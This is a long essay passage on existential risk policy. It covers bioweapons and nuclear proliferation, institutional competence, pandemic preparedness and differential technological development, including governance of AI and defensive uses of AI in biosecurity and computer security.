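Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that the success of a biological weapons programme depends on intangible factors. Her 2014 book, which Clancy cites, develops the argument by comparing the American programme, which ended in 1969, with the Soviet programme after 1972. Much of the skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by working together and can't fully write down, so a programme does worse when its scientists can't talk to one another.

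Kavita Berger contrasts American and Soviet biological weapons research in the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015). American scientists could exchange ideas with colleagues in universities, companies and allied countries. Soviet leaders kept laboratories apart to preserve secrecy and placed KGB agents in them. Some Soviet scientists made up results to avoid punishment for slow progress. One Soviet director tried to shield his institute from political pressure and let his staff solve problems together.

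Yet the Soviet Union built a larger programme than the United States. According to Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganisations weakened the American effort, while the Soviet Union produced large stockpiles despite its inefficiency. How much the leaders wanted the weapons seems to have mattered more than how freely the scientists could work.

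The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, may have limited the Soviet weapons programme even though it failed to prevent it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but continued the programme in secret, and the secrecy made its scientists less productive. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the openness of the American programme partly to its having ended before the ban.

Management may matter less in future. Eden asks whether the argument for its importance will still hold now that tools such as CRISPR gene editing have made some laboratory work much easier. If new tools replace skills that scientists used to learn from colleagues, a badly run programme loses less by keeping its scientists apart.

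Poor organisation also holds back defence. In the early 2000s the US National Institutes of Health set up regional groups of universities to study dangerous pathogens. Berger reports that they learned a lot but produced very few vaccines, drugs or tests, while regulations added to their costs and paperwork. In 2014 the agency replaced them with centres that focused on turning research into products. Better government management of science in general would have helped these groups too.

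### National wealth and the decision to build

Hymans studied states that had already decided to build nuclear weapons. Broad gains might also change how many states make that decision, and of these gains, political scientists have studied wealth most.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, tracked whether 154 countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, as well as with external threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy. Economic growth raised the chance that a poor country would seek nuclear weapons, but past a middle level of income, further growth lowered it.

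In a 2007 study, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke looked separately at which countries started nuclear weapons programmes and which ended up with weapons. Security threats mattered for both. Technological capability helped to explain which countries started a programme, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which ones acquired weapons. Countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, though countries that don't want the bomb are presumably more willing to sign.

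Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that states better able to make nuclear weapons, through their own capacity or with foreign help, are more likely to do so. But technical ability is only part of the explanation. Researchers at PNNL, a US government laboratory, tested their models against Singh and Way's records and found that the models predicted better when they included social as well as technical factors.

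All of this work depends on uncertain data. In his review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Sagan (2011) warns that researchers cannot be sure which states started programmes and later dropped them. Hymans removed Argentina from Singh and Way's list of states that had pursued the bomb because his research convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He also moved Yugoslavia up from exploring to pursuing. Only ten states have built the bomb, so a few such changes can alter a statistical result.

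Wealth makes nuclear weapons affordable, but most states that could afford them haven't built them. Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia are all American allies and have no nuclear weapons of their own, although they are richer than Pakistan and North Korea, which both have them. On this evidence, growth is most dangerous in a poor country that feels threatened and has no powerful protector, and it may reduce the danger in a country that is already rich and safe.

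### When institutions have protected the world

Smallpox eradication is a clear case of institutions removing a danger. When the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease was killing about two million people a year. Health workers found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost roughly \$300 million, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it during the Cold War.

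The Soviet Union was among the most useful contributors to the smallpox eradication campaign and the greatest threat to its success. It gave more than a billion doses of vaccine while also preparing smallpox as a weapon. Eden cites a report, based on a defector's warnings, that it produced the virus by the ton. Eradication made that weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and younger people grew up without immunity.

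Smallpox also shows why competence in weak states is valuable. The economist Scott Barrett calls eradication a *weakest-link* problem, since one country that fails can reinfect the rest. If ten countries still have the disease and each has an independent 90 percent chance of eliminating it, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 percent. Raising each country's chance to 99 percent raises the chance that all succeed to 90 percent. By contrast, a single capable state can develop a new weapon. Improving the health ministries of the poorest countries therefore adds a lot to protection and probably little to weapons development.

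Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. The treaty encourages countries to join by restricting trade with those that don't, and a fund pays poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. Monitoring has also worked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

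But the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, and no country's military power depended on them. Negotiators had far fewer such advantages in nuclear arms control. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and the remaining weapons could still cause a catastrophe.

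Hymans's findings make it harder to say how much credit treaties deserve for the small number of nuclear states. Some weapons programs whose failure looks like a success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed because they were badly managed, as in Iraq or Libya. The treaty may still have discouraged better-run countries from starting programs, but a study of countries that did start them cannot show this.

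### Preparedness, trust and Covid-19

Countries rated as more competent at handling epidemics did not always fare better in the Covid-19 pandemic. The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both had many more deaths per person than several countries with much lower scores.

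In a study in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared Covid-19 outcomes in 177 countries up to September 2021. Pandemic preparedness scores had no clear relation to infection rates or to the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections, and the middle- and high-income countries among them also had higher vaccination rates. If the relation was causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 percent, and raising trust between people in the same way would have reduced them by about 40 percent.

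Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable view of preparedness in 2023. Once they corrected for age and unrecorded deaths, they found that countries with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations and record fewer of their deaths, so raw figures make them look safer than they were. Corrected excess mortality seems a better test than recorded cases, which depend partly on how well a country counts them. The United States still did much worse than its score would suggest.

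Both findings can be true. Laboratories and trained staff help, but they help less when citizens ignore advice or politicians override it. This makes broad interventions harder to plan, because a donor can fund a laboratory much more easily than trust, which may itself come from years of good government. It is also unclear how far this applies to an engineered virus with a much higher death rate, since fear might make people cautious whether or not they trusted their government.

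### Making institutions better at their aims, or giving them better aims

Some members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, work on improving how institutions make decisions. People in this field distinguish *value-neutral* work from *value-oriented* work. Value-neutral work, such as developing better forecasting methods, helps institutions pursue whatever aims they already have. Value-oriented work tries to improve an institution's aims, or helps only institutions whose aims are already good.

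In a rough model, an institution's benefit to the world is the quality of its aims multiplied by its competence and its power. If the aims are harmful, the first term is negative, so more competence makes the result worse.

Better management in South Africa would have increased the danger from nuclear weapons in 1975, when the government aimed to build them, and reduced it in 1990, when the aim was to dismantle them safely and prove it. The country built its first nuclear device about five years after deciding to, the fastest of the later successes on Hymans's list, and made six in total. Around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, President F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and later let international inspectors examine its sites and production records.

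Defenders of value-neutral work can reply that most institutions aim to provide something people want, so making them all more competent should do more good than harm. They might add that well-meaning institutions will adopt better methods first. Sceptics answer that a few very harmful institutions could outweigh the rest, and that some harmful organisations adopt new methods quickly while many benevolent ones are slow. Some think untargeted improvement is about as good or bad as faster economic growth. If so, it raises all the same uncertainties as a general speed-up.

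The argument for competence is stronger for existential risk, since no government wants to destroy civilisation. When the danger is a mistake, competence helps whatever the government's other aims are. In November 1979 a training programme running on an American warning computer falsely showed Soviet missiles on their way, and officers had to work out that there was no attack. Better procedures in any nuclear state make such errors less likely.

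Competence helps less when a government knowingly accepts a risk that falls mostly on others. Suppose a new technology is worth 1 percent of a country's future but carries a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone. A government that cares only about its own citizens will go ahead, correctly by its own aims, while the rest of the world bears the same risk and gains nothing. Better analysis would stop the project if the true risk were 2 percent and the government had underestimated it, but if the risk really is 0.5 percent, the government will stop only if it comes to care about people elsewhere or makes an agreement with other countries. A government that fears losing a race to a rival will accept an even larger risk.

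The value of general competence therefore depends on whether the main dangers come from errors or from deliberate gambles. Nuclear false alarms and laboratory accidents are errors, secret weapons programmes are mostly gambles, and technology races involve many of both.

### Governments that speed up AI and oversee it

Governments are using their capacity both to speed up AI development and to limit its dangers, sometimes in the same document. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations. It also told officials to test the most advanced models for national security risks, and to make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models. The European Commission, which enforces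 those rules, announced a plan in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI.

Spending on promotion far exceeds spending on oversight. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided \$39 billion in grants for American chip factories. In 2024 Congress allotted up to \$10 million to the US AI Safety Institute, the body then responsible for testing advanced models. The ratio of 3,900 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance, because factories cost far more than testing staff and many of the chips will go into cars and phones. But it suggests that governments have treated promotion as more urgent.

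Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a state can build competent oversight quickly. The government created its predecessor in 2023 with £100 million and recruited senior researchers from leading AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The approach matches the one Hymans describes, with ample resources, scientists who direct their own work and a sense of national purpose. The institute has tested several major models before their release. However, companies give it access voluntarily and it cannot legally stop a release, so its findings protect people only when a company or a minister acts on them.

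China's regulator has the power that the British institute lacks. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, and hundreds of services have done so. But the assessment deals largely with political and other forbidden content. Better enforcement would make chatbots comply more closely with censorship rules, with little effect on whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

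## Speeding protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones

A government that pays for both chip factories and safety tests affects which of the two advances faster, whether or not it means to. Supporters of differential technological development want governments and donors to make that choice deliberately. They focus on the order in which technologies should arrive rather than on the overall pace of progress.

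### A change of order instead of a ban

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom introduced the idea of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. He thought bans were too weak, because somebody will probably develop a technology that promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, whatever the law says. An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a little smuggling does little damage, but not for a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild, since a single release could be fatal. However, people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

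In biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because it is very hard to stop a technology from spreading once many people have it. He regarded advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them and gained a lead over potential enemies. This view now looks too simple, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models equal investment in attack and defence favours attackers at first and defenders later.

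In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the idea into a general principle and suggested judging policies by how much advantage they give desirable technologies over undesirable ones. His *technology completion conjecture*, from the same book, holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Anyone who accepts it should expect a permanent ban on a dangerous technology to fail.

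The principle holds even if the conjecture is true, because the danger at any moment depends on which technologies exist together. In the engineered virus example, the virus becomes possible in year 11 and the countermeasure in year 22. If donors bring the countermeasure forward to year 10, both technologies still arrive, but cumulative risk falls from 0.11 to zero. Delaying the virus by eleven years would have the same effect. A temporary delay is also much easier to maintain than a permanent one. A ban with a 2 percent chance of failing each year has an 80 percent chance of lasting eleven years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a century.

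The conjecture is probably roughly right about major technologies and wrong about details. Clancy suspects that the main technological paradigms would eventually appear if history ran again, but thinks policy can probably have a big effect on when they appear and in what order. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives two examples of a better order. People could have developed vaccines before long sea voyages began, which might have spared the Americas their worst epidemics. They could also have built space rockets before nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would be less likely to wipe out humanity if some people lived off the Earth.

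Some bans hold for decades, so Bostrom's original pessimism looks a little overstated. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and most countries have kept to it. Demand can also change with people's attitudes. Hardly anyone wants to clone a human being, partly because so many people find the idea repellent.

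Changing the order helps only if a protective technology is possible. The essay *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates the reasons somebody might want an advance in AI to come in 50 years instead of 5. They may want another development to come first, want the change to be gradual, or simply want it further away. Only the first reason concerns order, and a delay doesn't serve it if nobody works on protection in the meantime.

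Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result favours speeding everything up together, but they accept that selective changes could do more to reduce risk. For example, they write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of how to apply the idea. They call a technology *risk-increasing* if it does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe, and they distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce the risk. *Safety technologies* modify the risky technology itself. *Defensive technologies* reduce the harm it can do without changing it. *Substitute technologies* provide similar benefits with less risk.

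| Kind | Against climate change | Against engineered or escaped pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Capturing carbon at a fossil fuel power plant | Building deliberate weak points into a virus studied in a laboratory |
| Defensive | Sea walls | Vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses |
| Substitute | Solar power | Vaccines for wild animals that don't use a self-spreading virus |

Safety technologies often fail when people add them late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with code locks. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, introduced them slowly, and may have set some codes to all zeros. Defensive and substitute technologies may be easier to introduce because they don't need the cooperation of the people who run the dangerous technology.

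Sandbrink and colleagues' proposal requires that people be able to foresee or identify a technology's effects and change its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. Their main example is low-emission energy, which governments began to support when fossil fuels were already in wide use.

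Solar power also shows how early support can change timing. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20 percent each time total shipments doubled, so ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth in shipments, cut it to about 11 percent of where it started. Each early purchase therefore brings the later low price closer. Sandberg considers the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings poor models by comparison. They probably sped up their technologies by a decade or more, but they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, and governments paid because they feared a rival.

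He also draws on Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson's 2008 rules for when a technological fix is likely to work. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked, and researchers should be improving a technical core that already exists.

Encryption that quantum computers can't break meets all of these conditions. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would crack nearly all the public-key encryption in use today. The US standards agency NIST asked for replacements in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024, before anyone had built such a machine. Protection is still incomplete because spies can record messages now and decrypt them later, and many organisations have yet to switch. Research on controlling very capable AI fits these conditions less well, mainly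 because people can't easily agree on whether a method has worked.

Sandbrink and colleagues have made their claims more modest over time. In 2022 they proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. By December 2023 their abstract described it as one lens among several, which could suggest policies for fuller examination but could not replace wider governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped Bostrom's term.

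### From technologies to ideas

In 2012, the AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the principle to *differential intellectual progress*, which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. This covers philosophy, mathematics and strategy as well as technology. In AI, it means that safety work should run ahead of capability work, so that people know how to make a superhuman system safe before they can build one.

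The writer Brian Tomasik went further than Bostrom, suggesting that technology as a whole tends to raise risk, with exceptions, and that people should speed up the social sciences and cosmopolitan attitudes relative to it. Bostrom's version compares one technology with another, so it doesn't address whether to slow technology as a whole. But Tomasik's version is harder to apply, because social science also has harmful uses, such as better propaganda, and nobody knows how much a given sum would advance cosmopolitanism.

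Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration* in a November 2023 essay as an alternative both to slowing technology and to speeding it up indiscriminately. He wanted builders to favour technologies that help defence more than attack, such as resilient infrastructure, protection from disease, computer security and ways of checking information. His examples include air filtration and the notes that social network users attach to misleading posts.

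Buterin also wanted these technologies to spread power instead of concentrating it, which can reverse the choice of what to speed up. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it makes regulation easier to enforce. Buterin thinks a defence that depends on one authority watching everybody is itself dangerous. Both put protection first, but they disagree about how far the state can be trusted to provide it.

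In a second essay, from January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if superintelligent AI were only a few years away and defences might not be ready. He preferred to start with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies, which could approve either all the chips or none. Although his proposal began with distrust of central control, this measure would let a few organisations restrict computing worldwide in an emergency.

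The term has since become looser. Matt Clifford, an investor who has advised the British government on AI, interprets defensive acceleration as building infrastructure for a future "where our values win", which could describe almost any national technology policy. Moulange offers a stricter test in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. He would choose the fields that matter most, develop their defence-favouring technologies earlier or further than the others, and plan in advance how defenders will get and use each one.

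### When forecasts fail

All these proposals require somebody to know which technologies are protective. Inventors have often been wrong about this. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Officials told him the work had no great military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing stealth aircraft.

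Bostrom's 2002 judgement that the world might need superintelligence early to protect it from nanotechnology may be another example. Collier recalls it in an exchange with Crawford, who takes it as a sign of how hard the future is to predict. Self-replicating machines now look far away, while AI has advanced quickly. Someone who had funded AI as a defence for that reason would have sped up what many people now consider the greater danger.

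Branwen observes in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often right about what will be possible and desirable, but almost always wrong about when. This is a problem for a proposal that is entirely about the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that forecasts for a danger and its safeguard are each typically off by five years, independently of one another. A safeguard planned to arrive two years before the danger would then arrive after it 39 percent of the time. With a planned lead of ten years, this would happen only 8 percent of the time. A protective project should therefore start early enough to allow for a bad forecast, and fine adjustments to the order are probably wasted effort.

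Sandberg replies that some effects are easy to foresee because they follow from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Making a dangerous virus more contagious carries an obvious risk of accidents and misuse. Forecasts are also more accurate when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, since people can learn from early versions, as they did with cars.

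A fund can benefit from judging only a few technologies. Suppose it considers 100 projects of equal size that it believes are protective, and it is right about 60. Backing all of them speeds up 60 protective projects and 40 dangerous ones, a margin of 20. If the fund has strong evidence on 20 of the projects and is right about 19 of those, backing only these 20 speeds up 19 protective projects and one dangerous one, a margin of 18, for a fifth of the money.

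### When speeding one technology speeds another

Even a correct forecast may not help if two technologies advance together. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this *technology coupling* and gave the example of whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain in software. Someone might fund neuroscience because they think emulation is a safer route to machine intelligence than designing an AI from scratch. But partial knowledge of the brain could let engineers build a brain-like AI before anyone could copy a whole brain. Bostrom thought such an AI might be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

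Coupling can reduce the benefit of a protective project without reversing it. In the engineered virus example, suppose that a research programme brings the countermeasure forward from year 22 to year 16, but its published results also bring the virus forward from year 11 to year 8. The world is then exposed for eight years, compared with eleven without the programme and five if the programme had not sped up the virus. Exposure grows only if the virus moves forward by more years than the countermeasure does, as it would if the virus arrived in year 4. But an earlier virus also leaves less time for treaties, norms and other preparations that take a fixed number of years, so a programme with strong coupling may be worse than it looks from exposure alone.

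The same problem arises in AI safety. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained game-playing programs and simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. They hoped this would help AI systems pursue goals that people can recognise but can't write down. Five years later the method helped make ChatGPT useful to ordinary customers, and ChatGPT's success set off a rush of investment in more capable systems.

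Christiano defended the work in 2023. He thought it had sped AI up only modestly, since companies would have found other ways to make their models useful. He also thought researchers needed systems of this kind before they could study harder safety problems, and that holding the method back might have left people unaware of how capable the models were, making later progress more sudden. His defense is plausible, but it depends on what companies would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe.

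A better score on a safety test can reflect greater general capability. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared many language models and found that about half of the safety tests they examined closely tracked general capability, so a company can improve its score on those tests by training a larger model. Research does more to put protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones if it makes a model safer at the same level of capability. Funders can check for this by comparing models of equal capability before and after researchers apply a method.

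### Who does the steering

Officials can also pick projects that are meant to speed up protection but may speed up danger. In 2011 two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The aim was to help the world prepare for a pandemic, but critics thought the experiments created the danger they were meant to reduce. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development began a \$125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses before they could infect people. Opponents warned that identifying the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic would also give terrorists a list of them, and the agency ended the programme in 2023.

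Sandberg is more hopeful about having many funders. If each can act alone, adding funders raises the chance that at least one backs a harmful project, but also the chance that at least one backs a protective project. If ten funders each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a harmful project, the chance that at least one backs it is 65 percent. The chance is the same for a protective project that each funder has a 90 percent chance of wrongly rejecting. A harmful project that looks protective also benefits from having more funders, so ten funders are safer than one only if they share what they know about danger.

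Crawford accepts that people can and should steer technology, which makes his case against steering it heavily more persuasive than a general defence of progress. He says it is hard to pick technologies in advance and hard to know which programmes will promote them. He hears much more abstract support for steering than analysis of what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he argues, support for steering soon turns into a general demand to slow down or stop, and he thinks this has happened with AI.

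He also thinks progress is fragile. Most inventive periods died out, and the one that began with the Industrial Revolution is an exception that people have to keep going. If he is right, steering carries a small risk of ending progress that has greatly improved human life. He therefore opposes licences for AI chips or training runs, and any agency that must approve a system before its release. But he is willing to see companies test AI models before release and monitor them afterwards, and he wants better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks.

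Collier replies that Bostrom proposed the idea because he thought slowing technology down was impossible, so it is at least as much about what to build as what to hold back. She points to the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting viruses in wastewater and killing germs with ultraviolet light, very little of which is regulation. She concedes that fear can go too far, and considers the American overregulation of nuclear power since the 1970s a terrible mistake that grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons.

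There is near agreement about building protective technologies. Crawford likes germicidal ultraviolet light because it might almost eliminate colds and flu, and Collier's friends like it because it might stop an engineered pandemic. Projects like this are the easiest to defend because they would be worth having even if the forecast of danger were wrong. The main disagreement is about restraining dangerous technologies. A mistaken ban can deprive people of a useful technology for decades, whereas a mistaken subsidy for air filters wastes money. But failing to restrain a technology that can cause extinction could be worse than either mistake, and Crawford's historical evidence includes no such case.

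Protection may already have a natural advantage. Clancy's *when technology goes bad* notes that people with good intentions can look for collaborators openly, while those who want to harm others have to work in secret. New technology also gives better tools to the people who police misuse, at least in a democracy. This is a good argument about terrorists, but it doesn't cover dangers from companies working legally and openly on something they expect to be beneficial, as AI companies do.

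### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the principle to AI. They proposed bringing forward particular uses of AI rather than speeding up or slowing down the technology as a whole. They suggested tools that help people forecast and judge evidence, help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, or address particular risks, for instance by automating safety research. Funders could collect the specialised data these tools need, pay for computing power and help institutions adopt the tools early. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as Forethought thinks it might, a six-month lead would cover as much progress as a five-year lead would have before.

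Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that one of these uses, automated safety research, already works on problems where researchers can score the results quickly. There is much less evidence about tools for judgement and negotiation. These tools also raise the problem of coupling, since a system that forecasts well for a peace negotiator will also forecast well for a general.

Biology offers a clearer result, because defenders improved their screening before a weakness became public. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers described how AI tools can redesign toxins so that the software that screens DNA orders fails to recognise them. The team had kept the method confidential while it worked with suppliers on a repair, and it restricted access to its most sensitive data. After the repair, the software caught on average about 97 percent of the designs that the team considered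 most likely to work, but some suppliers don't screen orders at all.

The largest attempts to speed up protective technologies have been in computer security, because attackers and defenders both benefit from finding a flaw and whoever finds it first has the advantage. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The seven finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about \$152 on average. The teams agreed to publish their systems, so attackers can use them too, at least to find flaws.

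AI companies have tried giving defenders a head start. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a scheme that gives vetted security specialists fuller access to its models' cyber abilities than ordinary customers get. In April Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release, but gave access to about a dozen large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

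It also said that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws found by then. This was early, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was powerful, but the figure suggests that repair takes much longer than discovery. Suppose that defenders know of 1,000 serious flaws and repair 100 a month, and that attackers get a similar model after six months. The attackers will find 400 flaws still open. If defenders repaired 200 a month, they would finish in five months. A model that found flaws twice as fast would only lengthen the list of repairs, so in this case money for maintainers would protect more than a better model.

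## Which broad improvements protect more than they endanger

Paying people to repair software is a narrow measure, so its effect on danger is fairly easy to follow. Most efforts to improve the world are much broader. Beckstead (2013) compared the two approaches in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. A donor who prefers the broad approach still has to decide which capacities to improve.

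Tyler Cowen thinks the choice is usually easy. In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), he wrote that good institutions are the best recipe for both growth and stability, and that improving them covers most of the cases that matter in practice. He accepted that the two aims will sometimes conflict, and offered no solution for those cases. Four questions help to find them:

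1. Does the measure push the research frontier, or does it spread what already exists? Only new discoveries can create a danger that the world has never faced, although spreading an existing tool, such as a machine that prints DNA, can also put it in worse hands.
2. Does it change what people can do, or how they choose? More ability helps good and bad projects alike, whereas better choices can stop a bad project.
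3. Does the protection arrive before the danger it has to meet?
4. Who receives the gain? A richer Denmark and a richer North Korea would have different effects on the rest of the world.

This is the principle of differential technological development, applied to general capacities instead of particular technologies. The answers can conflict, so a donor also needs a way to combine them.

### Five percent more danger, eight percent more protection

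Suppose a measure raises danger by 5 percent and protection by 8 percent. Danger here means the hazard rate the world would face if its protection stayed as it is, and protection means the total effort and equipment that hold the hazard rate down. The simplest way to combine them is

$$\text{hazard rate}=\frac{\text{danger}}{\text{protection}^{\,e}}$$

where $e$ is the effectiveness of protection. If $e$ is 1, doubling protection halves the hazard rate. The measure then multiplies the hazard rate by 1.05/1.08, or 0.972, so risk falls by 2.8 percent. If $e$ is 0.5, doubling protection cuts the hazard rate by only 29 percent, and the same measure raises risk by 1 percent.

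| Effectiveness $e$ | Effect of doubling protection | Effect of the measure on the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | cuts it by 16% | rises 3.0% |
| 0.5 | cuts it by 29% | rises 1.0% |
| 0.63 | cuts it by 36% | none |
| 1 | cuts it by 50% | falls 2.8% |
| 2 | cuts it by 75% | falls 10% |

So a measure can raise protection by a larger percentage than it raises danger and still make the world less safe. Protection is probably least effective where a single gap is enough for a catastrophe, as in the zero-day example.

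Timing can also determine whether a measure raises or lowers total risk. Let $e$ be 1 again, and suppose the world has to get through 50 dangerous years with a constant hazard rate. Suppose also that the extra danger starts at once and the extra protection comes later. The measure then lowers total risk only if the delay is shorter than about 18 years. If the dangerous period lasts 20 years, the delay must be shorter than about seven.

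The 5 percent is an average over everyone who benefits, so a donor can sometimes lower it by leaving out the few recipients who add most of the danger. At $e=0.5$, the measure would lower risk if it raised danger by less than 3.9 percent, and leaving those recipients out might achieve that without making protection any more effective.

### Catch-up growth in poor countries

Frontier growth comes from new discoveries, while catch-up growth comes from poorer countries adopting what richer ones already have. The argument that general growth endangers the world is mostly about frontier growth, including faster science. A village that gets electricity, or a city that gets clean water, is using technology more than a century old. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15 percent of the world's people but accounts for about 1 percent of research spending, so growth there adds very little to dangerous research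 for now.

Growth in poor countries also adds only modest protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer people to give up more consumption for safety, but countries that are still poor have little money to spend on safety for the whole world. A more immediate benefit might be fewer wars. In 2004 Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to study growth and civil conflict in 41 African countries, and found that a five-percentage-point drop in growth raised the chance of conflict the next year by about half. Antonio Ciccone disputed this in 2011, arguing that the result came from unusually heavy rain two years before a conflict, not from a recent drought. Even if the original finding is right, most civil wars don't threaten humanity's survival, though they do wreck the health services that would notice a new disease.

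The biggest risk from catch-up growth is that a country catches up and starts advancing dangerous technologies itself. China raised its research spending from about 0.6 percent of GDP in the mid-1990s to more than 2.5 percent in 2023, and it now competes with the United States at the frontier of AI. Its growth also lifted hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty, and few would wish it undone. But a donor who counts only existential risk can't assume that a large country's growth will remain catch-up growth. Nuclear weapons are a nearer concern, since Singh and Way found that growth made poor countries more likely to seek them until they reached a middle level of income.

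Growth is much safer in a small country with no powerful enemy. Such a country might take three decades or more to reach the frontier, as China did, and would add little once there. Its growth probably lowers existential risk slightly, if it has any effect. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) listed the long-run effects of the best health and development programmes as a question that still needed research. The strong reason to support such programmes is that they improve lives now.

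### Public health capacity

Clinics, laboratories and trained staff do better on timing, because they can be useful within a few years and against diseases nobody has thought of. In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of perhaps 20 million people. Nigeria already had an emergency centre and trained field staff for its campaign against polio, and officials used them against Ebola, tracing nearly 900 people who might have caught it. The outbreak ended after 20 cases and 8 deaths, while more than 11,000 people died in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

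Nigeria was lucky that Ebola arrived with one visibly sick man, and the virus is much harder to catch than Covid-19. The episode is still good evidence that capacity built for one disease works against another. Evidence from Covid-19 suggests that such capacity helps less when people distrust their government.

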